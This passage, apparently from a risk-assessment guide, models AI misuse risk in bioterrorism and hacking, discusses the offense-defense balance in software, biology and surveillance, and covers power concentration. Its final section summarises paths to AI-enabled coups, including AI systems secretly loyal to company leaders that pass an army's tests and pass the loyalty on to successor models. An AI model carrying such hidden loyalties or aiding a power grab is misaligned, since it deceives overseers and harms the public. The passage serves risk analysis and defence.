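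Averages can also mislead. Suppose that 1 percent of the million weak actors have a 0.5 chance of success at each step, while the rest are slightly worse than before, so that the average is still 0.1. We would expect about 156 of those 10,000 people to complete all six steps, whereas a uniform 0.1 gave only one success for the whole class. An assessor should therefore split any large class whose members differ a lot. The classes in the forum argument, "Americans" and "biology PhDs", are much too broad.

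The risk chain shows which actor is most likely to be behind an attack. Estimating expected harm also requires the damage done by each success. If each success by a strong actor did ten times as much damage as one by a weak actor, strong actors would cause 86 percent of the harm in a five-step chain, even though weak actors would carry out most of the attacks.

### When one step is much harder than the rest

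Sandberg and Nelson find that if the steps differ in difficulty, the hardest one mainly limits an actor. Montague (2023), in *Towards a Grand Unified Threat Model of Biotechnology*, argues that biology has such a step and that it rules out weak actors almost completely.

Montague presents this as a correction of Sandberg and Nelson, who he says argued that disgruntled students and hobbyists, as a class, represent most of the danger. Their abstract doesn't support that reading, because in it they name powerful actors as the likely culprits and consider weak ones more likely only when there are few steps. Montague may have been thinking of their warning about the direction of biotechnology, which is removing steps. His argument doesn't need the correction, because all three agree that one very hard step would change the answer.

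The step he means is finding out whether a new germ will spread. He argues that spread depends mostly on the surroundings, such as people's bodies and behavior, and very little on the germ's own genes, so nobody can work it out from the design. A developer would have to test one version after another under realistic conditions, which is slow and expensive and gives the authorities something to detect. He thinks AI wouldn't remove this obstacle, because developers lack data about the world rather than intelligence. He also thinks states mostly avoid such weapons because they have easier ways to make war. That leaves organizations with a cause and enough members to pay for the work, such as Aum Shinrikyo.

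If Montague is right about spread testing, helping weak actors with the other five steps achieves little. Suppose AI guaranteed that all million weak actors would succeed at those five steps, but each still had a one in 100 million chance at the sixth. The expected number of successes would be 0.01. Montague says spread testing is tens of thousands or even tens of millions of times harder than earlier steps, but he gives no measurements to support this range, and the conclusion depends on it. If each actor's chance were one in 10,000, the expected number of successes would be 100.

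His argument is also about new pathogens. He accepts that an attacker could skip the testing by using a germ whose behavior is already known, but expects defenders to cope much better with a disease they understand. That is a reason to expect a smaller catastrophe, but not to rule one out. The main danger could therefore come from powerful groups if the harm is a global catastrophe, but from weaker actors if it is an epidemic that kills 10,000 people.

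### Lone attackers, class by class

*Dual-Use AI Capabilities and the Risk of Bioterrorism* (Righetti, 2025), a report for the research organization GovAI, gives the most detailed public estimate for epidemics of that second kind. It covers attacks by one to five people, acting without direction from a state or a terrorist organization, who engineer a known virus. It defines an epidemic as more than 10,000 deaths within three years.

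His model multiplies six factors. The first is the number of people who could afford the equipment, and the second is intent, the share of them who would spend at least a month on an attempt in a given year. Two more make up success, namely the chance that a person could make the virus in a working laboratory and the chance that someone who could would also get past the other obstacles, such as obtaining materials and avoiding the police. The last two make up damage. They are the chance that a release becomes an epidemic (about 20 percent) and the average number of deaths if it does (about 2.5 million).

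Righetti then asks what would change if an AI system passed two tests. The first requires a trial to show that, with the system's help, the share of science graduates who can make the virus within three months rises by ten percentage points. The second requires expert judges to rate the attack plans that graduates write with it as satisfactory. The Active Site trial found no such rise with models from mid-2025. Where a table cell has two figures, the second is the value with AI. Multiplying the figures across each row gives the share in the last column.

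| Class | People | Would try, per million per year | Could make the virus | Would get past other obstacles | Share of epidemic risk |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| PhDs in laboratory biology | 150,000 | 0.3 | 20%, then 40% | 65% | 76%, then 21% |
| Science and engineering graduates | 20 million | 0.03, then 0.06 | 1%, then 11% | 26% | 20%, then 61% |
| Others | 200 million | 0.01, then 0.02 | 0.05%, then 1% | 26% | 3%, then 18% |

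The fifth column gives the share who succeed, which is how Righetti's text defines these figures, although several of his tables label them as the share who "would still be caught or otherwise stopped". The published totals fit the text's definition. If the figures are the share who succeed, the inputs imply that about 98,000 people could carry out such an attack without AI and 1.1 million with it, close to the published totals of 89,000 and 981,000. If they are the share caught, the inputs imply 233,000 and 3.1 million. The annual risk without AI is similar on both readings, at 0.15 percent on the first and 0.17 percent on the second, but with AI it would be 2.7 percent on the second, far above the published 1.05 percent. A reader who trusted the label would also wrongly conclude that science graduates already carry more than half the risk without AI.

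On the correct reading, the risk of an epidemic from a lone attacker rises from 0.15 percent a year to about 1 percent, and science graduates replace PhDs as the largest source of it. The risk from PhDs doubles, while the risk from graduates grows 22-fold. Graduates account for 67 percent of the risk that AI adds, the others for 21 percent and PhDs for 12 percent.

These inputs can also be used to test the forum argument. The others outnumber PhDs by about 1,300 to 1. Without AI, however, each PhD is 30 times as likely to try as one of the others and 1,000 times as likely to succeed, so PhDs as a class account for about 22 times as much risk. With AI, each PhD is only 15 times as likely to try and 100 times as likely to succeed, so the two classes account for almost equal risk. The reply to the argument is therefore right about the world without AI, but the argument becomes much stronger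 as AI replaces training.

Some of this shift comes from Righetti's assumptions. He stipulates the ten-point rise for graduates, so the model can't be evidence that AI will help them that much. He also assumes that twice as many graduates and others would try, because people are more willing to attempt something they expect to work. Without that doubling, the annual risk with AI would be about 0.7 percent, so the doubling accounts for nearly half the increase in risk. An uplift trial would not detect the rise in attempts.

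The planning test has no visible effect on the numbers, because Righetti leaves the chance of getting past the other obstacles unchanged. Righetti reasons that two effects would roughly cancel. AI would help people plan, but the people who succeed in the laboratory with its help would be less able on average than the few who managed it without AI.

People within each class differ in how long they will keep trying. Righetti estimates from past plots and a survey that the number of attackers still trying roughly halves each time the effort doubles, so about a third of those who put in one month would put in three, and 8 percent would put in a year. The survey's median answers imply that 85 percent of successes by science graduates without AI would come from people who kept at it for at least six months. To enable many more successes, an AI system would have to get people through the work in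 three to six months, before most of them gave up.

The model then adds a third capability, in which AI or another tool helps find a more dangerous virus. The number of capable people stays at 981,000, but the chance that a release becomes an epidemic rises from 20 to 30 percent, and average deaths rise from 2.5 million to 10 million. Righetti's estimate of expected deaths rises from 14,000 to 52,000 a year. This is enhancement, since the same people do more harm, and it adds three times as many expected deaths as the first two capabilities did.

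### What the reviewers thought

Six specialists and five forecasters with strong records reviewed the model and supplied their own figures. The brackets hold 90 percent intervals.

| | Righetti | Reviewers' median |
|---|---|---|
| Annual epidemic risk without AI | 0.15% (0.02–1.4%) | 0.1% (0.01–1%) |
| Annual epidemic risk with AI | 1.05% (0.15–12.75%) | 0.6% (0.1–3.3%) |
| Expected deaths a year without AI | 2,000 (146–35,000) | 2,000 (100–68,000) |
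| Expected deaths a year with AI | 14,000 (1,200–305,000) | 8,000 (550–250,000) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because the reviewers had read a draft with Righetti's estimates before they gave their own. They also disagreed more than the medians suggest. For some inputs, one reviewer's whole range lay above another's. The specialists as a group thought that AI would raise the number of capable people to about 350,000, roughly a third of Righetti's figure, and would raise expected deaths only from 5,000 to 7,000.

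Both groups also thought that the chance of a release becoming an epidemic differed between classes, whereas Righetti gives everyone the same chance and the same average death toll. His model therefore includes only half of the reply to the forum argument, because experts in it succeed more often but do no more damage when they succeed. If a PhD's successful attack killed four times as many people on average as anyone else's, PhDs would still account for about half of the expected deaths with AI.

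### The same sum for hacking

The calculation for hacking is similar, but there is far more data than for biological terrorism. In *Toward Quantitative Modeling of Cybersecurity Risks Due to AI Misuse*, Murray, Quarks and colleagues (2025) multiply the number of attackers, the attempts each makes in a year, the chance that an attempt succeeds and the damage in dollars. They estimate the harm in nine scenarios, from phishing by amateurs to espionage by the most capable states, first with negligible use of AI and then with AI systems that could solve increasingly hard problems on two hacking tests.

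Nine cybersecurity experts estimated the effect of AI for one scenario, discussed their answers and estimated again. For the other scenarios, language models simulated the experts. Where Murray and colleagues could compare the two, the models' estimates of the chance of success were similar to the experts', but their estimates of the increase in attackers and attempts were often lower.

The best models at the time increased the expected harm in seven of the nine scenarios. The increase was considerably larger for a model that could reliably solve every problem on the tests. AI didn't consistently help either low-skilled or high-skilled attackers more, and none of the four factors was the main cause across the scenarios. Murray and colleagues advise against basing decisions on the exact numbers, and models have improved a lot since 2025.

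A skilled attacker might seem to have less to gain, and for one factor that has to be true. No chance can exceed 100 percent, so a unit that already succeeds in 80 percent of its attempts can improve by a quarter at most, while an amateur who succeeds in 1 percent could in principle improve a hundredfold. The other factors have no such ceiling. With invented figures, and the value with AI second, the sum could look like this:

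| | Amateurs | State units |
|---|---|---|
| Attackers | 10,000 | 10 |
| Attempts each per year | 10 | 20, then 60 |
| Chance of success | 1%, then 5% | 80%, then 90% |
| Damage per success | $10,000 | $5 million |
| Expected harm | $10 million, then $50 million | $800 million, then $2.7 billion |

AI adds $1.9 billion to the harm done by the state units and $40 million to the harm done by the amateurs. A ranking by percentage would still put the amateurs first, because their harm grows fivefold while the state units' grows by a factor of 3.4. Assessors who want to know where AI adds the most harm should compare the dollar amounts, since a large percentage increase on a small baseline may not be worth much effort.

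Murray and colleagues' choice of scenarios limits what they could learn about newcomers. They dropped combinations that seemed unrealistic, such as an amateur attacking critical infrastructure. That is sensible for a model of present attacks, but if AI gave amateurs this ability, it would be a clear case of enablement that none of the nine scenarios would show. They did pair some scenarios to see whether AI lets the same kind of attacker take on larger and better-defended targets. They also assume that every attacker in a scenario has full access to the AI's dangerous abilities, which overstates the gain for people who can't get around a model's safeguards.

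### Intent is mostly guesswork

Education statistics give the number of people in each group, and trials can improve the estimates of success, but there is no comparable source for intent. Righetti therefore looked for similar events. He found about two cases in thirty years of science graduates who might have chosen an epidemic weapon if they could have made one, which gives roughly 0.01 per million per year. Recorded plots against American presidents give about 0.1. He chose a figure between the two, 0.03, for graduates. For PhDs he chose a figure ten times as high, partly because they know that such weapons are possible and have a better chance of making one. The 2001 anthrax letters also support a higher figure for PhDs.

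The public record probably misses many attempts. It contains about eight American incidents involving the poison ricin this century, or 0.3 a year, but some specialists told Righetti they believed more than ten people a year had such intentions. Intent can also change quickly, as when a widely reported attack inspires imitators.

Righetti's 90 percent interval for how many PhDs would make an attempt runs from 0.03 to 3 per million, and the ranking of the classes changes within it. At the bottom of the interval, PhDs are no more likely to try than graduates, and graduates carry most of the risk even without AI. At the top, with the other inputs unchanged, PhDs carry 72 percent of the risk even with AI. So the model can't settle whether experts or newcomers are the greater danger. It does show that the most useful missing fact is how likely PhDs are to try, which police and intelligence agencies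 are better placed than AI companies to find out.

### A few attacks could cause most of the deaths

Damage is uncertain in a different way, because a few events can account for most of the total. *Existential Risk and Cost-Effective Biosecurity* (Millett and Snyder-Beattie, 2017) uses earlier research that found that deaths from chemical and biological terrorism follow a power law. An attack that kills ten times as many people is about a third as likely. Each tenfold increase in attack size therefore brings about three times as many expected deaths, and most of the expected deaths come from events too rare to appear in the record.

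Righetti's estimate of damage has the same problem. Most of the sources he compared imply an average of 1 to 4.5 million deaths per epidemic. Leaving out epidemics that kill more than 100 million people lowers that range to between 0.4 and 1.1 million. So an assessor's view of a few extreme cases can change the answer more than a large uplift trial would.

His headline death tolls are also medians from simulations with very wide ranges. Expected harm, strictly speaking, is the average, which is much higher because the distribution is skewed. If the uncertainty is roughly lognormal, meaning that the logarithm of the death toll follows a bell curve, his intervals imply averages about four times as large as the medians, or about 8,000 deaths a year without AI and nearly 60,000 with it.

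Even a correct estimate of expected harm doesn't show how likely different levels of harm are. Paté-Cornell (2025), a specialist in risk analysis, calls probability times consequences a simple but insufficient definition of risk, and instead describes risk by the chances that losses will exceed different levels. Two classes of actor can have the same expected harm when one kills a few people every year and the other has a tiny chance of killing millions. A government might reasonably treat them differently, so an assessor should report each class's expected harm and its chance of exceeding a few levels of harm.

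### States and groups are missing

Righetti deliberately leaves out states and larger organizations. He chose lone attackers partly because they are among the least able to succeed today, so AI could make the most difference to them. That is a good reason to study them, but his shares therefore divide up only the risk from lone attackers. He suggests treating his total as a lower bound on the biological risk from such AI systems.

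Other work on AI and biology often has the same gap. Mauroni's *The Continued Overreaction to AI and Biotech* quotes a warning by Rebecca Hersman, a former head of the US Defense Threat Reduction Agency, and Cassidy Nelson, co-author of the risk chain model. They wrote that the focus on individuals leaves threats from states and terrorist groups "dangerously under-examined".

Adding one class of actor, somewhat capable groups, shows how much risk Righetti's model could be missing. One assessment he cites gives such groups a 40 to 50 percent chance of making a pandemic weapon without AI. Suppose one group tried every fifty years, with a 40 percent chance of success and the same 20 percent chance that its release became an epidemic. The annual risk would be 0.16 percent, about as much as from all the lone attackers in his model without AI. The rate of one attempt every fifty years is invented,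 but a rate of zero is hard to defend given Aum Shinrikyo's attempt.

Estimates for states can draw on at least some history. Millett and Snyder-Beattie assume about one biological crime or terrorist incident a year, with at most tens of deaths. For biological warfare, they assume a 10 percent annual chance of an event that kills between tens and thousands of people, and a 1 percent chance of one that kills thousands to tens of thousands. If typical events in these three categories kill 10, 1,000 and 10,000 people, the expected deaths per year are 10 from crime and terrorism and 200 from warfare. States would then account for about 95 percent of the expected deaths, though they would carry out only a small minority of the attacks. Most of the recorded cases predate the treaty banning biological weapons and involve countries that have since ended their programs. The rate for a government with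 a secret program and advanced AI could be much lower or much higher, and no published model in this group estimates it.

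## How to judge whether defenders gain as much

The estimates of expected harm were mostly based on changes in what attackers could do, with no change in their targets. But defenders use AI too. A model that finds a flaw in a hospital's software can help a criminal break in, or it can help the software's developer fix the flaw first. An assessor who counts only the criminal's gain will overestimate the danger.

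Researchers who study war call the relative ease of attack and defense the *offense-defense balance*. In *What Is the Offense-Defense Balance and How Can We Measure It?*, the political scientists Glaser and Kaufmann define it as the cost of the forces an attacker needs to take territory divided by the cost of the forces the defender has deployed. If it takes a $30 million army to drive a $10 million army out of a province, the ratio is 3 to 1.

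Hackers don't take territory, so "offense-defense balance" in cybersecurity can instead refer to what each side spends, how much damage attacks do, or how inconvenient security becomes, as Lohn (2025) points out in *The Impact of AI on the Cyber Offense-Defense Balance*. He collected nine arguments that attackers have the advantage and nine that defenders do, and concluded that the subject is too varied for one answer about which side AI will help. An assessor should therefore ask about one harm at a time, as when sorting threats by who gains capability.

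### Society, rivals and citizens

When the threat comes from a new actor, nearly everyone else is a defender. In *Considerations Influencing Offense-Defense Dynamics From Artificial Intelligence*, Corsi, Kilian and Mallah (2024) treat society as a whole as the defending side and argue that attackers often have the easier job, because exploiting one weakness takes less coordination than protecting everything. But new actors tend to get a capability late, so the test is whether protection reaches the likely victims before then.

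An incumbent may get the capability first, so there may be no such delay. The defenders are also different: rival states, citizens, courts and the incumbent's own staff. A rival great power may have equally good AI, but a citizen usually doesn't.

Even rival states don't always benefit from better defense. *The Offense-Defense Balance and The Costs of Anarchy* presents a model in which two states choose how heavily to arm and whether to attack. They do best when defense has a large advantage. A moderate offensive advantage is the worst case for them, because they have to arm heavily to deter each other and any war is large. When offense has a large advantage, war is likely but tends to be shorter and less destructive. In this model, AI that improved defense from very weak to moderately weak could leave both states worse off.

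### When both sides search harder

Even if AI helped attackers and defenders equally, the balance between them could change, as Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019) show in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*. For example, a wall along half a border stops hardly anyone, because an invader can go around it. Extending it along the whole border may stop everyone, so doubling the wall's length gives the defender much more than twice the protection.

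They apply the same reasoning to *zero-days*, software flaws that an attacker knows about and the defenders don't. Let a program have *N* flaws, and let one unit of effort find one flaw on average. The attacker puts in effort *A* and the defender *D*, neither of them more than *N*, and what one side finds has no bearing on what the other finds. The attacker's expected number of zero-days is then

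*A* × (*N* − *D*)/*N*

The expected number of flaws the attacker can use is the number it finds multiplied by the share the defender has missed. If there are ten flaws and each side finds one per unit of effort, the attacker can expect 0.9 usable flaws when both sides spend one unit. That number rises to 2.5 at five units each, then falls to 1.6 at eight and zero at ten, when the defender has found everything. Growing investment on both sides therefore favors the attacker until each side can find half the flaws, and the defender after that.

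The early rise depends on the attacker's effort growing too. If the attacker stays at one unit of effort while the defender goes from one unit to eight, the attacker's zero-days fall steadily from 0.9 to 0.2. So the dangerous phase comes from attackers who can scale up along with the defense, and AI makes scaling up easier for everyone.

The formula counts a flaw as harmless once the defender has found it, but someone also has to fix it. If defenders fix only a share *p* of what they find, and both sides put in the same effort *x*, the attacker is left with *x* × (1 − *px*/*N*) usable flaws.

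| Effort on each side | Usable flaws if defenders fix all they find | If they fix 80% | If they fix 20% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.9 | 0.9 | 1.0 |
| 3 | 2.1 | 2.3 | 2.8 |
| 5 | 2.5 | 3.0 | 4.5 |
| 8 | 1.6 | 2.9 | 6.7 |
| 10 | 0 | 2.0 | 8.0 |

The turning point is at *x* = *N*/(2*p*). If *p* is a half or less, both sides find every flaw before reaching it, so defenders who fix less than half of what they find end up worse off whenever both sides get better at searching.

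Garfinkel and Dafoe also drop the assumption that the two sides' discoveries are unrelated. If automated tools lead both sides to the same flaws, the defender benefits, because the attacker can't use a shared discovery for long. In *Fuzzers vs. AI*, Groß (2026) measured the overlap between the flaws found by an AI system and by a *fuzzer*, a tool that generates test programs and runs them to see whether anything breaks. Google uses both on the JavaScript engine in its Chrome browser. Over six months the AI found 45 vulnerabilities and the fuzzer found 37, with a 25 percent overlap. In separate experiments, the overlap was roughly 60 percent.

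By either figure, a defender with only a fuzzer would miss many flaws that an attacker with AI could find. The comparison doesn't show how many of the same flaws two AI systems would find, which is what matters once both sides have AI.

Attackers don't always gain first and defenders later. Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern. Fully covering a weak point must stop attacks there, and defenders who invest enough must be able to cover every weak point. At some lower level of investment, there must be gaps that attackers can use. The attack as a whole must fail if it fails at every point.

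Missile defense probably doesn't meet the second condition, because if a ship fired enough interceptors to cover every path, they would collide with one another. Suppose each interceptor stops its missile 80 percent of the time and every missile that isn't stopped hits the ship. Ten missiles against ten interceptors would produce two hits, and a hundred against a hundred would produce twenty, so more investment on both sides keeps helping the attacker.

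### Software: finding flaws is the fast part

Defenders have had early use of strong models long enough to show where they get stuck. In early 2026, Claude Opus 4.6 found 22 vulnerabilities in the Firefox browser in two weeks, according to *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026). Mozilla, which makes Firefox, rated 14 of them high-severity, equal to almost a fifth of all the high-severity Firefox flaws fixed in 2025.

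In April, Anthropic launched Project Glasswing, which gave selected defenders early use of Claude Mythos Preview. By October the project had verified at least 129,000 flaws, according to *Anthropic Expands Claude Access for Vetted Cyber Teams* (The Hacker News, 2026).

Repairs have been much slower. Anthropic (2026) publishes a dashboard of the flaws its models find in open-source software, which volunteers often maintain. By 2 November the models had found 37,966 candidate flaws. Outside security firms had checked 6,376 of these and confirmed 94 percent. Anthropic had reported 5,087 flaws to 680 projects, which had patched 629, or 12 percent. In May, according to a copy of the figures kept by the open-source security project Openwall (2026), Anthropic had reported 1,596 flaws and projects had patched 97, or 6 percent. Between May and November the share patched doubled, but the number of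 reported flaws without a patch tripled, from 1,499 to 4,458.

Between those dates the projects patched a little over three flaws a day. At that rate they would need nearly four years to clear the November backlog, even if nobody reported another flaw. If open-weight models keep trailing by six to seven months in hacking, attackers will have models as good as Mythos Preview long before the maintainers catch up.

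The backlog overstates the danger somewhat. Anthropic sent 3,225 of the reports to maintainers without an outside check, so some are probably wrong. Maintainers may also be dealing with the worst flaws first.

VulnCheck's *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026) is much harsher. VulnCheck, a company that tracks vulnerabilities, counted only 217 entries marked as fixed in Anthropic's public ledger. *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reported that number as the project's result. The dashboard's count of fixes is nearly three times as high, but still small compared with the number of reports.

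The jump in duplicates from 2 to 1,670 in two months looks more like a clean-up of Anthropic's records than support for VulnCheck's further claim that other people were finding the flaws while Anthropic held them back. Anthropic's *About this dashboard* (2026) defines a duplicate as a match with another of the company's own findings. VulnCheck's better point is that attackers are known to have used only 2 of the 442 catalogued flaws it credits to Anthropic. The flaws may be of little use to attackers, or few attackers may yet have a tool that finds them.

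A patch protects only those who install it. Releasing one also helps attackers find the flaw, because they can compare the old version with the new. Suppose AI cuts the time attackers need to turn a patch into a working attack from 30 days to 2. A bank that takes 5 days to install patches used to be safe and is now exposed for 3 days. A clinic that takes 60 days used to be exposed for 30 days and is now exposed for 58. The same speedup therefore adds 28 days of exposure for the clinic and only 3 for the bank.

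### Proofs that a flaw isn't there

Defenders could escape this race for some flaws by proving that their software doesn't contain them. In *formal verification*, someone writes a mathematical statement of what a program must never do and a proof that it never does it, and a computer checks every step of the proof. This used to take experts years. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (October 2026) reported that Claude had proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. The work, done with the verification company Theorem, also found bugs that had gone undetected for years.

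In Garfinkel and Dafoe's terms, a proof lets the defender cover every weak point of one kind at once, so an attacker who searches ten times harder for that kind of flaw still finds nothing. This is the best evidence so far that AI could bring software to the phase that favors defense.

The proofs cover only part of what could go wrong. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that they apply to 239 points where test programs call the libraries, for inputs under 64 megabytes. They also assume a mathematical model of Linux on RISC-V, a processor type much less common than the x86 chips in most servers. A week later, the security firm Zellic published a proof covering complete behavior on x86, but only for a single program. Leip (2026), in *Announcing Zellic's and V12's Work on x86 Binary Formal Verification*, calls it the first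 of its kind.

A proof also can't rule out a mistake that nobody thought to describe. Tolmach and Klaus (2026), in *The proof is in the spec*, argue that as proofs get easier to produce, the hard part becomes deciding what to prove. For example, a billing system can show one customer another's bill without crashing. Automated tools rarely detect such *logic bugs*, as Anthropic's *Finding logic bugs without general-purpose bug oracles* (2026) explains, and a proof that a program won't crash doesn't rule them out. Keles (2026), in *Formal Verification is Not Verifiable*, is very optimistic about formal verification but still doesn't feel much confidence when he hears that someone has verified a system.

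### Small organizations as newcomers to defense

The clinic in the patching example is also a new actor, but on the defending side. The question is whether AI gives it enough skill to protect itself against a competent attacker.

AI can supply some of what the clinic lacks. Lohn notes that smaller organizations can't afford large security teams or the most talented people, and an AI system can explain a warning or check a server's settings at any hour. But someone at the clinic still has to approve the change, take the machine out of use and deal with whatever stops working. Large suppliers have people for this. Red Hat's *Navigating Mythos and Project Glasswing Findings* describes standing procedures for receiving reports, ranking them by risk and issuing fixes, designed to handle an industry-wide rise in discoveries.

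Small software projects may even be worse off, because other people's AI gives them more work. VulnCheck reports that the maintainers of curl, a widely used program for transferring data, had rejected 19 of 34 published reports from Anthropic's scanner as not being vulnerabilities, confirmed six as low-severity, and not yet assessed the other nine. A large team has time to read 34 reports for six minor flaws, but a few volunteers may have to put off other repairs to do so.

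So if AI helps close the gap, it will probably do so through suppliers rather than by turning every clinic into a capable defender. Lohn points out that a target's defender can be a different organization, since software companies, antivirus firms and others do much of the work. If a supplier finds a flaw, fixes it and installs the fix overnight on every customer's machines, the clinic gets the same protection as the bank without hiring anyone. But these fixes don't protect old equipment that no longer gets updates, or stop an employee from giving away a password.

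*How Could Formal Verification Help with Cyber Resilience?* makes a similar point about proofs. It recommends also looking for measures that work sooner and on larger programs, especially for organizations with few resources. Researchers could test direct help with a trial like those in biology, giving an AI system to a randomly chosen half of a group of clinics and comparing how long known flaws stay unfixed in each half.

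### Biology: designs are quick, protection is slow

Garfinkel and Dafoe leave attacks with germs to future work, but their conditions are still useful here. The obstacle is the second condition, that defenders cover every weak point. A vaccine usually protects against one disease, so defenders can't prepare one for every germ somebody might make. Masks, clean indoor air and protective equipment work against many germs, including unknown ones, so they come closer to full coverage. But people have to manufacture, pay for and store them before an attack.

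AI can speed up vaccine design, but design was already quick. Moderna settled the design of its Covid-19 vaccine in January 2020, two days after scientists published the virus's genetic sequence, and American regulators authorized the vaccine that December. An AI system that produced the design instantly would have saved only two days, because trials, manufacturing and review took up the rest of the eleven months.

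When cases in an epidemic double every week, defenders who deploy protection ten weeks sooner face an outbreak about a thousand times smaller. AI would therefore help defenders most by shortening trials and production, or by spotting an outbreak earlier. Detection also depends on physical work, since software can't recognize a new germ until somebody has collected and sequenced a sample.

Attackers also have to do physical work, as the laboratory trials showed, and this is the main reason to think defenders still have time. But an attacker needs only one working laboratory, while defenders need equipment for millions of people, so if AI improves designs equally for both sides, the attacker will probably benefit sooner. An assessor should compare the expected date of a dangerous capability with the date by which protection could be in warehouses and buildings, and should not count a defensive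 design, however clever, until someone has made it.

### Surveillance: a defense the attacker can forbid

Software companies and hospitals can at least buy the tools that attackers use. A citizen in the city with 100,000 cameras can buy the same AI model as the police but gain almost nothing, because the model is useful for surveillance only to somebody who has the cameras. Encryption can protect the citizen's messages, and a mask might hide their face on the street, but the government can ban both.

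This is the hardest case for anyone who expects the two sides to keep pace. More investment on both sides doesn't give the defense full coverage, because the government writes the rules for both. People's protections against the government are mostly institutional, such as a court that can forbid the program or officers who refuse to run it. AI that makes the cameras more useful doesn't automatically make the court stronger, and it can remove the need for the officers. AI may give journalists and opposition parties some help in searching public records, but only if the government has to publish them.

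### Does the balance shift for long?

One view is that a new technology rarely gives either side a lasting advantage. The losing side has a strong reason to adopt the winner's tools, and attack and defense require much of the same knowledge. Lohn notes that scholars have debated for decades whether hacking favors offense and still don't agree. That would be odd if the advances in that time had given one side a decisive lead. The expected wave of phishing after ChatGPT's release also didn't come, which fits this view.

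However, a shift can do a lot of harm before it ends. Garfinkel and Dafoe give the example of machine guns and barbed wire, which moved the balance in Europe sharply towards defense before the First World War. Many historians think leaders failed to notice, and the result was years of trench warfare.

AI also has features that could make a shift larger or longer. Software is easy to copy, so an attacker can scale up in an afternoon. A criminal can use a new tool on the day it comes out, while a hospital first has to make sure that it won't disrupt patient care. Lohn lists defenders' need for reliability and their heavier bureaucracy among attackers' advantages. The number of flaws can also grow, unlike in the simple formula, because each better model can find flaws that earlier ones missed and people keep writing new software. Garfinkel and Dafoe expect automated tools to favor defense decisively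 only if defenders can find a large majority of their flaws faster than new ones appear.

The reassuring view that defenders gain as much as attackers depends on defenders being able to copy what attackers do. That assumption is reasonable for software, where the proofs and the Firefox results suggest that anyone who can repair things quickly will be in a good position in the long term. It is much less plausible for biology, where defenses take years to build, and least plausible for repression, where the people under attack may never get a comparable tool.

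### A checklist for a new capability

Corsi and colleagues list six factors that affect the balance: what a system can do, who has access to it, how easily people can adapt it, how it spreads, what safeguards it has and what kind of society it enters. An assessor who has already sorted the threat can turn these into narrower questions.

1. **Who defends against this harm, and is their AI as good as the attacker's?** If the attacker is an incumbent, name the rival, court or group of citizens.
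2. **Which step of the defense is slowest?** Measure what AI does for that step. Faster discovery is little use to a team that is already behind on repairs.
3. **Which spreads first?** Estimate when likely attackers will get the capability and when protection will reach the slowest group whose failure would matter. If the attackers come first, treat the capability as offense-dominant and set a date to check again.
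4. **Could defenders ever cover nearly every weak point?** If they can't, or if new weak points appear faster than they close old ones, don't expect more investment to favor them eventually.
5. **What happens to the defender with the least money and staff?** Find out whether it can use the protection itself or get it from a supplier.
6. **Can the attacker ban or switch off the defense?** If so, a better defensive tool won't be enough, and the assessor should look at who could stop the attacker from doing that.

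## How to assess threats from people already in power

When a government can outlaw encryption and masks, the main restraint on it is people who can refuse its orders. Some, such as judges and legislators, have a legal right to refuse. Many more, such as police officers, clerks, soldiers and engineers, can resign, talk to a journalist or work slowly. The head of an AI company also depends on such people. AI could let leaders do without many of them. This could lead to *power concentration*, in which a small group gains control over others and normal checks can no longer limit or reverse that control.

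### What AI adds to existing power

The more people a leader needs for a secret plan, the less likely it is to stay secret. Suppose a plan requires *n* people, and each has a probability *r* of exposing it. If they decide independently, the chance that nobody talks is (1 − *r*)ⁿ. When *r* is 1 percent, a plan involving 500 people has a 0.7 percent chance of staying secret, compared with 61 percent for 50 people and 95 percent for five. AI that cut the number from 500 to 50 would therefore make secrecy more likely than not, even if each person remained just as likely to expose the plan.

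People don't decide independently whether to obey orders. *Compute-Sovereignty Capture* (2026), a study of how civilian control of armed forces could fail, draws on research into coups which suggests that military units are more likely to obey when they see signs of who is in control and expect others to go along. One officer's refusal may therefore encourage hundreds more, or it may achieve nothing if the leader can replace that officer the same day. In either case, a leader who needs fewer people runs less risk of a leak or a mutiny.

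AI also makes it cheaper to watch people, and there is evidence from China that this surveillance reduces unrest. *AI-tocracy* (Beraja, Kao and colleagues, 2023) compared records of local unrest since the early 2010s with police purchases of face-recognition systems. Places that had unrest bought more of these systems in the following quarter. Because police buy the systems where they expect trouble, comparing places with many and few of them wouldn't show whether they reduce later unrest. The researchers instead looked at weather that makes protests more likely. This weather led to less unrest where the police had already built up more face recognition. AI bought by other government agencies had no such effect.

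Police agencies that bought more AI technology hired fewer staff afterwards and shifted towards skilled desk jobs. So AI replaced some officers, but the police still needed people to run it. Beraja and colleagues don't claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

Leaders may also get capabilities that nobody else has. A company's executives can use a new model before its release, and a government can demand early access or keep a model secret. If the model is much better at planning, hacking or persuasion than anything their opponents have, these leaders may win contests they would otherwise have lost.

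### How a small group could stage a coup

*AI-Enabled Coups* (Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar, 2025), published by the research organization Forethought, combines these effects into a single argument. It argues that anyone who wants to seize a country has always needed many others to cooperate, and that those people can refuse. AI that surpasses human experts at the relevant tasks, such as military operations, strategy and administration, would remove this obstacle. The paper then describes three ways this could happen.

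The first threat is that a head of state or a military commander could replace soldiers and officials with AI systems that openly obey only that leader. A soldier can refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but a robot will obey it unless somebody has designed it to refuse.

Hidden loyalty is more useful to the head of an AI company, who has no army, than to a leader who has one. The company's leaders could build systems that seem to serve customers but are secretly loyal to the leaders. An army might test such a system, find nothing wrong and put it in charge of weapons. AI systems that help develop their successors could also pass the loyalty on to them.

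The remaining way is exclusive access, where only a few people in a company or government could use AI with superhuman skill in weapons development, strategy, persuasion and hacking. They could use it to gain power gradually until they were strong enough for a coup. Davidson and colleagues conclude that a very small group, or even one person, could seize power this way, even in an established democracy.

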